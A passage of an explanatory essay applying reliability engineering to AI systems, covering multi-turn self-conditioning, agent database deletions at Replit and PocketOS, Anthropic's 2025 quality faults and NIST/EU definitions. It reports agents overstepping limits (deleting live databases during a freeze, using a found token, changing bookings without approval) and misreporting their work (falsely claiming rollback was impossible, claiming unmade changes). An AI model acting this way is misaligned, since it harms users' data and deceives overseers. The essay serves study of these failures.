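In a new conversation with the same requirements, the answer comes from P(a | u₁, u₂, u₃). The original conversation differs only by including the model's earlier text, a₁ and a₂, which may contain invented pastries alongside the user's facts. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, a wrong guess is an error. A fresh sensor reading could overwrite the error in the pump controller, but new messages in a conversation don't replace earlier ones, so the wrong guess stays even after a correction.

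Other patterns are consistent with this explanation. Correct programs from split conversations were 27% longer than correct programs from single messages, which suggests that they contained leftovers from earlier attempts. On programming and mathematics tasks, models scored 30.9% on average when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4% when they first attempted one in the last fifth. The second comparison is weaker evidence because nobody controlled when the first attempt came. A correct answer also ended the conversation, so some successful first attempts may have counted as late for that reason alone.

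### Errors planted in a model's history

In these conversations, the effect of a model's own mistakes is mixed with the effects of missing information and longer text. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used a simpler task to separate them in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, such as 88 for "alarm" and −31 for "coach". Each turn named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total and reply with the new total. All the necessary information was available from the start.

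Sinha and colleagues then replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones, choosing what share were wrong, and measured accuracy at the 100th turn. They counted a reply as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so a planted mistake could not lower the score just by carrying over into later totals.

Smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the beginning even when the history was correct, so the length of the conversation alone reduced their accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose. Much larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect after a correct history but also got worse after one with errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They suggest that it results from training models to predict the most likely next token, since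 a transcript full of wrong sums is more likely to continue with another wrong sum. Self-conditioning is one way an agent's hazard rate could rise during a long task.

When Alibaba's Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning before each reply, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier reply was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be because the models' training rewarded them for completing tasks, or because the software deleted their earlier reasoning from the history. Prompting Google's Gemma 3 models to think step by step did not stop earlier errors from lowering their accuracy.

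By contrast, the two reasoning models in Laban and colleagues' test, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others. The running total involves no guessing, so a model that works through each turn carefully can ignore its earlier replies. In the problem about Andrew's pastries, however, the model has to recognise that it doesn't yet have enough information. The reasoning models' answers were also 33% longer than the others', and longer answers tended to contain more assumptions. Reasoning may therefore keep a model from copying its mistakes but not from guessing too early.

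Most work that people give to agents is very different from adding numbers. Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of failed agent runs and estimated that something like self-conditioning occurred in 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on a simulated shopping website and 48% in a simulated household. They acknowledge that it is hard to judge which steps were correct in such tasks.

### Resetting a conversation as a repair

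Once the basement pump has a new shaft seal, it will run as well as before. Engineers often assume that replacing a component gives a fresh start, after which earlier breakdowns have no effect on later ones. Correcting a model within a conversation is different, because the correction adds new text but leaves the old text in place. Starting a new conversation is the closest equivalent to replacing a part. The wrong turn hasn't changed the model's weights, so only the transcript needs replacing.

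Laban and colleagues tested several ways to present the same requirements. These are the average scores on four of the six tasks:

| How the model received the requirements | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| All in one message in a new conversation | 90.9% | 84.4% |
| One at a time, then all again in a final message | 76.6% | 66.5% |
| One at a time, repeating the earlier ones each time | 65.3% | 61.8% |
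| One at a time, without repetition | 59.1% | 50.4% |

The final message in the second row also told the model that its earlier answers were wrong. GPT-4o then had every requirement, but scored 14 points lower than in a new conversation. The wording differed slightly, but the main difference was the old conversation above the list of requirements. On Bruneau's recovery curve, this would correspond to a service that improves after the repair but does not return to its normal level.

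The scores can also be used to estimate roughly what share of failed conversations each repair would fix. Without repetition, GPT-4o failed 40.9% of the time. If the conversations that had already succeeded still count as successes, the final message fixed 17.5 of those 40.9 percentage points, or 43% of the failures. A new conversation fails 9.1% of the time. Even if all of those failures happened on tasks where the split conversation had also failed, starting again would fix 78% of the original failures.

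Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to start again when a conversation goes badly, and to put everything into one message. This works only if the user notices the problem, which is hard when a wrong answer looks plausible. Restarting also discards any useful work in the old conversation. It can't undo changes an agent has already made to outside data, and it doesn't help with a blind spot.

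Users can save effort by asking the model to summarise their requirements and then pasting the summary into a new conversation. The 90.9% figure comes from lists that people had checked, so it does not show how well this works. A model that has invented a croissant may include it in the summary, and it would then appear in the new conversation as one of the user's facts. Pan and colleagues recommend that agents record where each item in their memory came from. In a chat, users can do a simple version of this by copying only their own messages into the new conversation.

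Agents that work for hours need to condense their history automatically. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) describes a method in which a model repeatedly summarizes its work and continues from the summary, because models tend to reason more reliably from short texts. Sinha and colleagues tried a simpler method on a task where the model keeps a running total, retaining only the most recent turns. Accuracy improved as they kept fewer turns, but this was possible only because the latest total contains everything the model needs. If that total is already wrong, deleting the history makes the next addition more reliable but doesn't correct the total.

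Asking models to check their previous total before each addition was less successful. It helped Gemma 3 at first, but the checks used up the space available for text. Qwen3's reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

### Whether newer models recover better

The models that Laban and colleagues tested all date from spring 2025 or earlier, and there is too little evidence to say whether the 39% loss has shrunk since then. Qwen3's results with planted errors are a reason for optimism, because most leading models now reason before they answer. *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Schweim and Ahmad, 2026) tested models on chains of tasks with checkable answers and found that GPT-5 recovered from errors most often. However, the ability to complete long chains correlated only partly with the ability to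 recover, and some smaller models recovered well.

Other work from 2026 suggests that the problem persists in some form. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tested models on data analysis over many turns. Mistakes specific to long tasks accounted for 52% of GPT-5.4's failures and 69% of Kimi K2.6's. The most common kind was a step that was correct in itself but relied on a wrong result from an earlier turn. The percentages are shares of failures, so they don't show how often the models failed or whether they would have done better after a reset. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), agents that chose one step at a time rarely recovered from an early mistake, while those that compared the consequences of several sequences of steps recovered consistently.

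Researchers also disagree about the cause. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the loss to a gap between what users mean and what models understand, and argues that larger models alone won't close it. It proposes having a second model rewrite the user's messages as explicit instructions, which reduced the loss considerably. This explanation fits the invented pastries, since even a very capable model can't know what Andrew baked until the user mentions it. But it doesn't fully explain why GPT-4o still did much worse after the user had restated every requirement than it did in a new conversation. The user's intent was explicit by then, so the earlier conversation must have continued to interfere.

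A capable model could also avoid the problem by asking a question or waiting for more details. Laban and colleagues found that scores rose by only about one percentage point when they warned models that the user might reveal the requirements gradually. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, from July 2026, makes the test harder by having users change their requirements as well as add to them. A model then can't avoid mistakes just by waiting, because an answer that was right at one turn may be wrong at the next.

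Repeating the original test on current models would show whether the loss has shrunk, but it could shrink because the models make fewer early guesses rather than because they recover better. Researchers could measure recovery directly by planting the same wrong answer in each model's conversation history, restating all the requirements, and comparing the result with one from a new conversation.

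## The deletion of a production database by Replit's agent

Starting a new conversation doesn't restore a file or database that an agent has already changed. In July 2025 an agent from Replit, whose service builds and runs software from plain-language requests, deleted a user's live database. The user, Jason Lemkin, is the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. He was posting about the project as it went along, so the record of the incident is detailed, though mostly from his side.

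Lemkin was building an app that held records of executives and companies. On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted the database during a freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing without his permission. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. According to the agent's messages, it deleted the database because it panicked when some queries came back empty, and rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and reported on 19 July that it had worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

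In a post quoted by Fortune (2025), Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database, the one behind the live app, and wrote that this "should never be possible". The wording of the freeze, the number of records and the number of warnings come from Lemkin's account, and reports of the warnings differ slightly. SaaStr mentions eleven warnings in capital letters against changing code, while The Register mentions the eleven warnings after a passage about the agent inventing 4,000 fictional people. The Stack noted that Lemkin had not published his exact prompts, and doubted that such a quickly built project should be called production.

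The agent's statement that it panicked is weak evidence about the cause, because a model asked why it did something generates a plausible explanation rather than a log of what happened.

### Prevention

The freeze existed only as text in the conversation. The agent still had permission to delete data, and no software checked its commands before they reached the database. An instruction makes a forbidden action less likely, but a permission setting can block it whatever the model writes. Suppose an agent has a 1-in-1,000 chance of breaking a freeze on each command, independently of the others. If it runs 100 commands a day for nine days, it has a 59% chance of breaking the freeze at least once.

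Both the model and the surrounding software therefore failed to prevent the deletion. Lemkin had ordered a freeze, but SaaStr concedes that nobody there had expected the preview and live versions of the app to share a database. Lemkin reported that when he tried to impose another freeze on 20 July, the agent broke it within seconds.

### Detection

Lemkin's posts suggest that he noticed the loss himself when he returned to the project, and that the agent confirmed it when he asked. An empty database is easy to notice. Most wrong changes are much harder to notice, as Microsoft researchers found with a test environment called ThinkingBox.

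In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 507 invented business tasks, such as refunding an order, changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. Each model tried each task 20 times, with another model playing the customer. Software then compared the resulting database with the one a correct run would have left. The agent could take any route to that result. For 30 tasks, a model also judged the agent's final message.

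Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a task in which a traveller asked for a quiet room. The agent replied that it had added the request, but the field for special requests was still empty. In another task, an employee with read-only access to an admin panel asked for permission to make changes in it. The agent tried to grant this, got an error saying that he already had access, and then told him that it had updated his access.

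Li and colleagues looked back at 121,680 runs by 12 models, of which 79,853 had failed, to see how many of the failures looked finished:

| Signs of a finished run | Share of failed runs with these signs |
|---|---|
| A closing message that asked no question | 84.86% |
| The same, plus at least one tool call of a kind that changes data | 80.88% |
| Both of these, plus no explicit error in the last tool response | 67.24% |

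In 98.95% of the failed runs, the database differed from the correct one. A field had the wrong value in 77.61%, the agent had made an unwanted change in 43.30%, and a required change was missing in 25.36%.

These signs are weak evidence that a run succeeded. Even if all 41,827 successful runs showed all three, at least 56% of the runs that looked finished had failed, compared with 66% of all runs. A monitor that checked every tool response instead of only the last one, and raised an alarm at every error, would probably do so in many runs that ended well. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of its runs but met an average of 1.68 tool errors per run.

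The failure rates themselves don't carry over to ordinary offices because the tasks are synthetic, some of the models are weak, and the comparison is strict. An agent fails if it leaves a missing-parcel ticket open instead of putting it on hold. But for 477 tasks the test doesn't check the final message, so an agent that did the work correctly and then described it wrongly would pass.

Li and colleagues gave each failed run one main label. On average across models, 79.9% of failures were labelled as the agent not recovering from a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful search. This label took priority when several applied, which inflates its share. The result still qualifies the Princeton finding that agents cope well with injected tool faults. Many of those faults went away on a retry, while the employee's request required the agent to change its plan by removing the old access,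 granting the new one and opening a ticket.

### Containment

Replit's software did not confine the agent's work to a test copy. A Replit blog post quoted by PulseAugur confirms that apps had used one database for both development and live customer data. The database's history survived, contrary to the agent's claim, and this limited the damage. Before the incident, Neon, which supplied the database, had described how Replit could return to any moment within a set period by branching from the stored history, without copying all the data.

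PocketOS, a startup that makes reservation software for car rental firms, had much less protection in April 2026. Its founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and its backups with a single command to the hosting company, Railway. Railway confirms that the agent found a long-lived token, a kind of digital key, stored on disk. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the token's broad permissions let the agent access the live environment from a test environment, and Railway's interface did not require confirmation.

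The backups sat on the same storage volume as the data. According to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume also deletes its backups, which protect against mistakes in the data but not against losing the volume. The data and its backups were therefore exposed to a common-cause failure, as two pumps are when they share a faulty controller. The newest of Crane's other backups was three months old.

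Railway already gave anyone who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo the deletion, but deletions through its programming interface took effect at once. Another customer had lost a volume that way on 13 April, less than two weeks before the PocketOS deletion. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee explained that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

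### Restoration

In Lemkin's case, the software restored the data after a person decided to use it. The model hindered recovery by giving a false report about what Lemkin most needed to know, which was whether the data could be restored. He could have given up on data that was still there. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide said a rollback included database changes. According to TechTarget, Masad explained that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". That would explain why it lacked the information, but not why it confidently claimed to have destroyed every version. Software that lists the available restore points would have been a better source than the agent.

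Railway's staff eventually restored PocketOS's data from a disaster-recovery snapshot. Crane says he alerted Railway within ten minutes, yet Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. This kind of recovery isn't available for every deletion. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased data inside a running database asked for similar help. Railway replied that the two cases were very different because PocketOS had lost a whole volume.

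Engineers usually measure recovery by three quantities. Time to detect runs from the failure until somebody notices it, and time to restore runs from the failure until acceptable service is back. Rollback success is the share of attempted rollbacks that return the system to a correct earlier state. PocketOS detected its failure quickly but took a long time to restore service. According to Lemkin's posts, the Replit database was restored within about a day of his reporting the loss, but the posts don't establish when the deletion happened. His one successful rollback isn't enough to establish a success rate.

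The age of the restored data also matters. If Railway had found no snapshot, PocketOS could have been running again quickly from its old backup, but without three months of bookings.

Rollback helps only with failures that somebody has detected. If operators detect a share d of failures and can reverse a share r of those, they repair d × r of the total. About 33% of the failed ThinkingBox runs lacked at least one of the three signs of completion. If operators detected only that share of failures, raising rollback success from 90% to 100% would increase the share repaired from 29% to 33%. Raising detection to 90% while rollback success stayed at 90% would increase it to 81%.

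Late detection also means that a rollback discards more correct changes. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes a day to a booking system and 2% are wrong. If nobody notices for a week, restoring the old database removes 140 wrong changes along with 6,860 correct ones. It is then probably better to find and repair the wrong records individually, which requires a log of what the agent changed.

### Learning

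Within days, Replit announced separate databases for development and live use, better rollback, a planning mode in which the agent cannot change code, and agent access to the company's documentation. NDTV reported that Masad also promised a refund and a postmortem. According to Replit's documentation as of December 2026, the agent cannot modify the production database and can read it only through a separate copy.

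That is a much stronger barrier than the freeze, but it still relies partly on the user. When a user publishes a new version, the agent's changes to the structure of the development database carry over to the live one. Replit flags any that might remove data and waits for approval. If the agent has renamed a column and the user doesn't confirm that it is a rename, the column's data is lost. So the final check may fall to someone who chose the service because they don't know how databases work.

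Rolling back to a checkpoint now leaves the live database unchanged, and Replit provides a separate way to restore that database to an earlier state. This protects new customer records when a user only wants to undo some code, but a user who wants to restore both the code and the database must know to do it in two steps.

Lemkin doubted that planning mode would enforce a code freeze. His objection is fair for anyone who wants the code left untouched, but it matters less for the app's customers, who see new code only after somebody publishes it.

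All these changes were to the surrounding software. Developers can also train the model, as Microsoft did with Qwen3.8-27B. In one ThinkingBox task, a traveller asks to move a $1,450 booking from a suite to a cheaper room, which requires a manager's approval. The model made the change without approval in 15 of 20 runs, refunded money and marked the ticket solved. After training on other tasks, it left the booking and payments alone in all 20 runs, according to Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them*. The number of tasks it completed correctly in all 20 runs rose from 38 to 107 out of 507. The trained model still failed at least once on the other 400, so the permission checks are still needed.

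### Actions that nobody can roll back

The hotel example also shows the limits of database recovery. Restoring the booking record would not bring back the refund or undo the agent's message to the traveller. The hotel could ask for the money back, but getting it would depend on the traveller and the bank. It could send a correction, but the traveller might already have cancelled other plans. If the message had contained another guest's details, the hotel could not make them private again. On Bruneau's recovery curve, service might return to 100% within minutes even though the harm remained.

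An agent's permissions should therefore depend on whether its actions can be undone. It can work freely in a disposable copy of the database. Changes to live records should be logged and reversible, and the credentials that allow them should not also allow the deletion of backups. Even read access needs care if the agent can also send email, because it could then disclose a customer's record.

Microsoft recommends human approval for changes that are hard to reverse, although it hasn't measured how much this would help. Someone who has to approve hundreds of harmless changes a day may stop reading them.

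Another option is to delay the irreversible part of an action. Railway now holds every deleted volume for 48 hours, including those deleted through its API, and Replit keeps a removed production database for seven days. A company could hold outgoing payments for an hour while software compares them with the orders. The delay has to be longer than the time it takes to notice a mistake. Two days is enough to notice a missing database, but the traveller whose quiet-room request was never recorded may not find out until check-in.

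## Anthropic's 2025 faults that lowered answer quality without an outage

In August and early September 2025, three faults in the software behind Anthropic's Claude models lowered the quality of some answers without stopping the service. When a service's answers get slightly worse, its users may never be sure that anything has changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, explains what went wrong.

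### Three overlapping faults

The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's routing software mistakenly sent some ordinary short requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for a coming version that could take in a million tokens at once. Those requests got worse answers. The fault initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic sent many more short requests to those servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

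The routing was also "sticky", so a conversation that reached the wrong server usually stayed there. Some users therefore got a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Even if each message had been routed independently, a misrouting rate of 0.8% would give someone who sent 45 messages a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. The share of requests misrouted peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

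On 25 August Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The fault occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should have been very unlikely, so the answer to an English question might contain a Thai greeting, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic withdrew the change.

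The third fault came from an attempted repair. In December 2024 engineers had found that the TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, when it should always choose that token. Parts of the calculation ran at different precision and so sometimes ranked different tokens first. The engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 (the postmortem gives both the 25th and the 26th) they removed it and installed new code meant to fix the cause.

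The workaround had been hiding another defect, in a fast, approximate routine for finding the most probable tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the routine returned completely wrong results. Rounding differences usually lead to another acceptable wording, but this routine could discard the most probable token altogether. The defect appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before the routine and whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic confirmed the defect in Haiku 3.5 and withdrew the code from that model on 4 September. It withdrew the code from Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported similar problems, and from Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although engineers could not reproduce the fault there. It then switched to an exact routine, which was slightly less efficient.

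Anthropic published shares of affected requests only for the routing fault, so nobody outside the company can tell which of the three faults did the most harm.

### Why the tests missed them

Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety tests on a change, has engineers try it out, and releases it to a small group first. A fault that affects few requests barely changes an average score. Suppose a model answers 90% of test questions correctly on the right servers and 70% on the wrong ones. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, its average falls by 0.16 percentage points, which is too little to detect with a test of 1,000 questions, where the standard error is about one point. If 16% are misrouted, the average falls by 3.2 points, which the test would probably detect, but only if its questions were routed the same way as customers' requests. Sending a hundred questions directly to each group of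 servers would be a far better test, because it would show the full 20-point difference.

Another reason Anthropic gives is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A model that writes a wrong token and then corrects itself may still pass the test question. This resilience helps users, but it also hides the fault from the people who could repair it.

Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the search for the faults because they limit engineers' access to conversations that users have not submitted as feedback. The reports it received were contradictory because the faults had different symptoms and affected different models and platforms. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's routine traffic change.

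Users had begun complaining in early August. Anthropic could not at first tell their reports from the usual complaints, but the number kept growing and it opened an investigation late in the month. It fixed the routing on 4 September and had installed the fix on its own platforms and Google's by 16 September. It has since developed tests that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and added a check for unexpected characters before a change goes live. It also promised to test quality continuously on the servers customers use, and to build tools for investigating complaints without exposing private conversations.

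### What an availability figure records

An ordinary outage is much easier to notice. OpenAI (2026) reports that on 23 July 2026, some users of ChatGPT, its programming interface and its coding tool Codex got errors between 7:44 a.m. and 2:26 p.m. Pacific time. An infrastructure provider's maintenance system had included more network devices than intended and cut routes into and out of one region. After a partial recovery, the provider's automatic protection against malicious floods of traffic caused a second wave of errors. BTW Media reports that OpenAI opened its incident record at 8:36 a.m., 52 minutes after the errors began. Engineers started moving traffic out of the region 13 minutes later.

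The outage lasted 6 hours and 42 minutes. If we count all of that as downtime and ignore July's other incidents, OpenAI's availability for the month was 99.1%. But OpenAI did not disclose what share of requests failed. If one in ten failed during the outage and traffic was even, 99.91% of the month's requests succeeded. Pingoru's *OpenAI Outage History* (2026) counts every hour in which OpenAI's status page had an open incident of any severity. For July that was 448 hours out of 744, which would leave OpenAI without an open incident only 40% of the time.

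The first two calculations would have missed Anthropic's faults, and a count of open incidents would have included them only after Anthropic opened an incident. Anthropic's status page entry *Model output quality* (2025) marks the incident as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began.

Monitoring software can count errors without processing the content of users' requests. When ChatGPT failed again two days after the July outage, users got error 503, the standard code for an unavailable service, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026). A misrouted Claude request got a reply that looked normal, so only someone able to judge the answer would know it was poor. Users can also respond to an outage by waiting or trying another service, but a programmer who receives a subtly wrong program has no reason to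 do either.

If A is the share of requests that get a reply (availability) and p is the chance that a reply does not meet the user's need, the share of requests that succeed is A × (1 − p). When A is 99.9% and p is 2%, this share is 97.9%. Raising availability to 99.99% would add less than 0.1 percentage points. A fault that raised p from 2% to 3% would lower the share by about one percentage point without changing availability.

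A fault that lowers answer quality can also affect about as much traffic as an outage. If traffic was even, the 0.8% of requests misrouted over the 24 days before 29 August equals the number the service would handle in 4.6 hours. The comparison is rough, because a misrouted request got a worse answer rather than none, and many of those answers may still have been good enough.

### Whether detection has improved

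Anthropic investigated another run of complaints in spring 2026. Its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes them to three product changes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that neither the API nor the models' weights were affected.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In its internal tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits. Users complained that the tool had become less intelligent, and most kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

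The second change, on 26 March, was meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug caused the software to delete it at every later turn as well. Claude had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and trials by staff. An unrelated change to the display also hid the bug in most sessions, and finding the cause took more than a week.

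On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of tests while removing the instructions line by line, and one test showed that the new instruction lowered quality by 3%. They withdrew it on 20 April.

| Fault or change | Introduced | First fix or reversal | Days |
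|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Wrong token selection (Haiku 3.5) | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September | 9 or 10 |
| Lower default effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Deleted reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Word limits | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

These dates do not show that detection became faster. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the lower default was a deliberate choice, not a hidden bug, and took a month to reverse. Anthropic also says it could immediately confirm that the programming interface and the software that runs the models were unaffected, which may reflect better checks after 2025. But its internal tests again failed to reproduce the problems at first, and it says users' reports allowed it to find them. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent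 Claude Code quality reports*, wrote that the complaints were "grounded in real problems".

Anthropic has since promised to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code, to test every change to the instructions on each model, and to introduce risky changes gradually. It will be hard to judge from postmortems alone whether these measures work, because postmortems cover only the faults that somebody found.

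### The bathtub curve

When users say that a model has got worse, it may sound as if the model has aged. Engineers describe ageing in machines with the bathtub curve, which plots the hazard rate over a product's life. *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* (2026) explains that the curve describes the average behaviour of many identical items. The rate starts high because some items have manufacturing defects, stays roughly constant during useful life, and rises again as items wear out.

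In *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024) propose applying this curve to AI. They attribute early failures to flawed designs, mislabelled data and too little testing. An example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting offensive messages shortly after its release in 2016. Random failures come from unexpected inputs during use. Wear-out occurs when the data a model learned from no longer match the world, or when a recommendation system learns from responses to its own recommendations and offers users an ever narrower choice.

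Mishra and colleagues also carry over two averages from engineering, mean time to failure for items that are not repaired and mean time between failures for items that are. They put AI in the second group and call it "better than new" because developers intend each version to outperform the last. They want downtime to include periods when a system is running but gives incorrect or unreliable answers, a definition that would have covered Anthropic's faults.

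Mishra and colleagues' case study uses incidents from OpenAI's public status page between 1 May and 21 October 2024, so it counts a wrong answer only if OpenAI reported a problem. They attribute 17 incidents to ChatGPT's software, or one every ten days. The table gives the software's failure rate as 9.8 a day, which must mean 9.8 per 100 days. The rate was high at first and then levelled off. They label this pattern as early failures followed by random ones, but call the labels "purely suggestive".

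That caution is justified, since ChatGPT was not new in May 2024; it had been open to the public since November 2022. OpenAI released GPT-4o that month, which might count as a fresh start, but surges in demand caused seven of the incidents. A popular new feature can cause a surge without being defective.

Mishra and colleagues also approximate a system's reliability by multiplying the reliabilities of its data, model, computers, software and people, which assumes that these fail independently. Anthropic's third fault occurred only when new software, a defective routine and particular batch sizes coincided. Assigning it to one component would be arbitrary, and testing the components separately might not have revealed it.

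### What changes when the weights do not

A model's weights do not wear out, so a hosted model can get worse only if something else changes. At Anthropic, changes to the serving software lowered answer quality in August 2025, and changes to the instructions did so in April 2026. The tools, the mix of questions and the correct answers to the same questions can also change.

Outdated knowledge looks most like wear. If 1% of the facts a model has learned become false each month, about 11% will be wrong after a year. But a pump wears mostly because it runs, while a model goes out of date as fast on a disk as it does answering a million questions a day. A new pump of the same make would also fix the problem, whereas a fresh copy of the model would be just as outdated. Systems that keep learning from their users are different, because use can change them.

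Mishra and colleagues propose measuring the mean time to data drift, the average time until incoming data differ significantly from the training data. Operators would compare the two with statistical tests and record how long each difference took to appear. A bank could use this measure to schedule updates to a fraud detector as criminals change their methods. The result depends on how large a difference the bank chooses to count, and some differences do no harm. The method can also miss harmful changes. If the company behind the billing assistant raises its late fee, customers will keep asking about the fee in the same words, so the incoming data will look normal while the answers become wrong.

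A bathtub curve that restarts with every release fits hosted services better. *Ensuring AI's trustworthiness*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website, suggests something similar when it describes several "partly overlapped" bathtubs. Suppose a service has a 2% chance of a serious new fault on each of the ten days after an update and a 0.2% chance on every other day. It would have about one fault a year if it were updated yearly, but about seven if it were updated every ten days, because it would never leave the early phase. Smaller updates probably carry less risk each and deliver repairs sooner, so updating once a year isn't necessarily better. Still, the example suggests that the long flat stretch of the curve, where mean time to failure is most useful, may hardly exist for a service that changes every week.

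### Updates as repairs

Pan and colleagues treat a retrained model or a changed policy as a repair, as engineers do when they model how a product improves over time. Unlike a new pump seal, which restores a known design, an AI update produces a system that nobody has used before. Developers hope each release will be "better than new", but not every release is. Anthropic's lower default effort fixed the frozen screens but made the answers worse, and its new token-selection code removed one numerical fault and exposed another.

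An average score can hide losses on particular tasks. If an update fixes 30 of 1,000 test tasks and breaks ten others, the score rises by two percentage points, but the product is worse for a customer who depends on those ten. Developers can find such losses by comparing results on the same tasks before and after the change, with enough repeated runs to separate a real loss from ordinary variation.

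Returning to the previous version is usually the safest repair because people have already used it, but it can still go wrong. OpenAI (2026) reports that on 25 July 2026 an incompatible configuration disrupted ChatGPT for about 51 minutes until engineers rolled it back. A bug in the deployment system then let automated software reinstall the same configuration, and the service failed for another 34 minutes.

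Any such change can invalidate earlier test evidence, so Pan and colleagues say the written case for a system's reliability should list the changes that require new tests. If a system modifies itself, they would count each change it keeps as a new version to be tested again. For the billing assistant, a full retest requires at least 119 conversations without a serious failure. Weekly updates would require about 6,200 conversations a year, and somebody would have to judge each one.

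Retesting only what an update affects would take less work, but developers would have to know what it affects. A limit on the length of Claude's messages made the model worse at programming, which few people would have expected from what looks like a change in style.

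## How NIST, the EU AI Act and reliability engineers define the terms for AI

A retest produces useful evidence only if its readers agree on which property it measured. Three documents apply the words reliability, robustness and resilience to AI with partly different meanings: a voluntary guide from NIST, the US standards institute; the European Union's AI Act, which is binding law; and the 2026 paper in which Pan and colleagues adapt the methods of reliability engineering.

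### NIST's framework

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) is a voluntary guide to help organisations manage the risks of AI. Its third chapter, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness*, takes most of its definitions from a 2022 international vocabulary, ISO/IEC TS 5723. The chapter's definition of reliability is almost the same as the one used in general engineering. Robustness is a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". A resilient system can "withstand unexpected adverse events or unexpected changes", or can keep working through change and degrade gracefully when necessary.

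The chapter lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Reliability, robustness and accuracy come under "valid and reliable", which NIST treats as the base for the rest. Resilience comes under "secure and resilient". Robustness and resilience are in different groups, although their definitions overlap. For example, if a chatbot still performs well when customers unexpectedly start dictating their questions instead of typing them, it has maintained its performance in new circumstances (robustness) and withstood an unexpected change in use (resilience).

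Just after defining resilience, NIST describes it as "the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event", which is different from withstanding the event. A pump that runs through a flood has withstood it and has nothing to return from, while one that jams and restarts ten minutes later has returned to normal without withstanding the flood. Woods would call withstanding the flood robustness and returning to normal rebound.

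After defining reliability, NIST explains it more loosely as a goal of "overall correctness" under expected use. A chatbot that answers 99% of questions correctly has high overall correctness, but if its errors are independent, it has only a 37% chance of answering 100 questions without an error. NIST also extends robustness beyond the classical idea to include unanticipated uses, and says the system should limit harm to people in unexpected settings, which testers cannot list in advance. The framework contains no formulas or pass marks, leaving the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgement.

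NIST is revising the framework. The White House told NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). None of those changes concerns the definitions of reliability, robustness or resilience.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 applies only to high-risk AI systems. Annex III lists uses that make a system high-risk, such as assessing people's creditworthiness or screening job applicants. Other systems are high-risk because they are part of certain products, such as medical devices, regulated under the EU safety laws in Annex I. A chatbot that answers questions about phone bills is normally in neither group.

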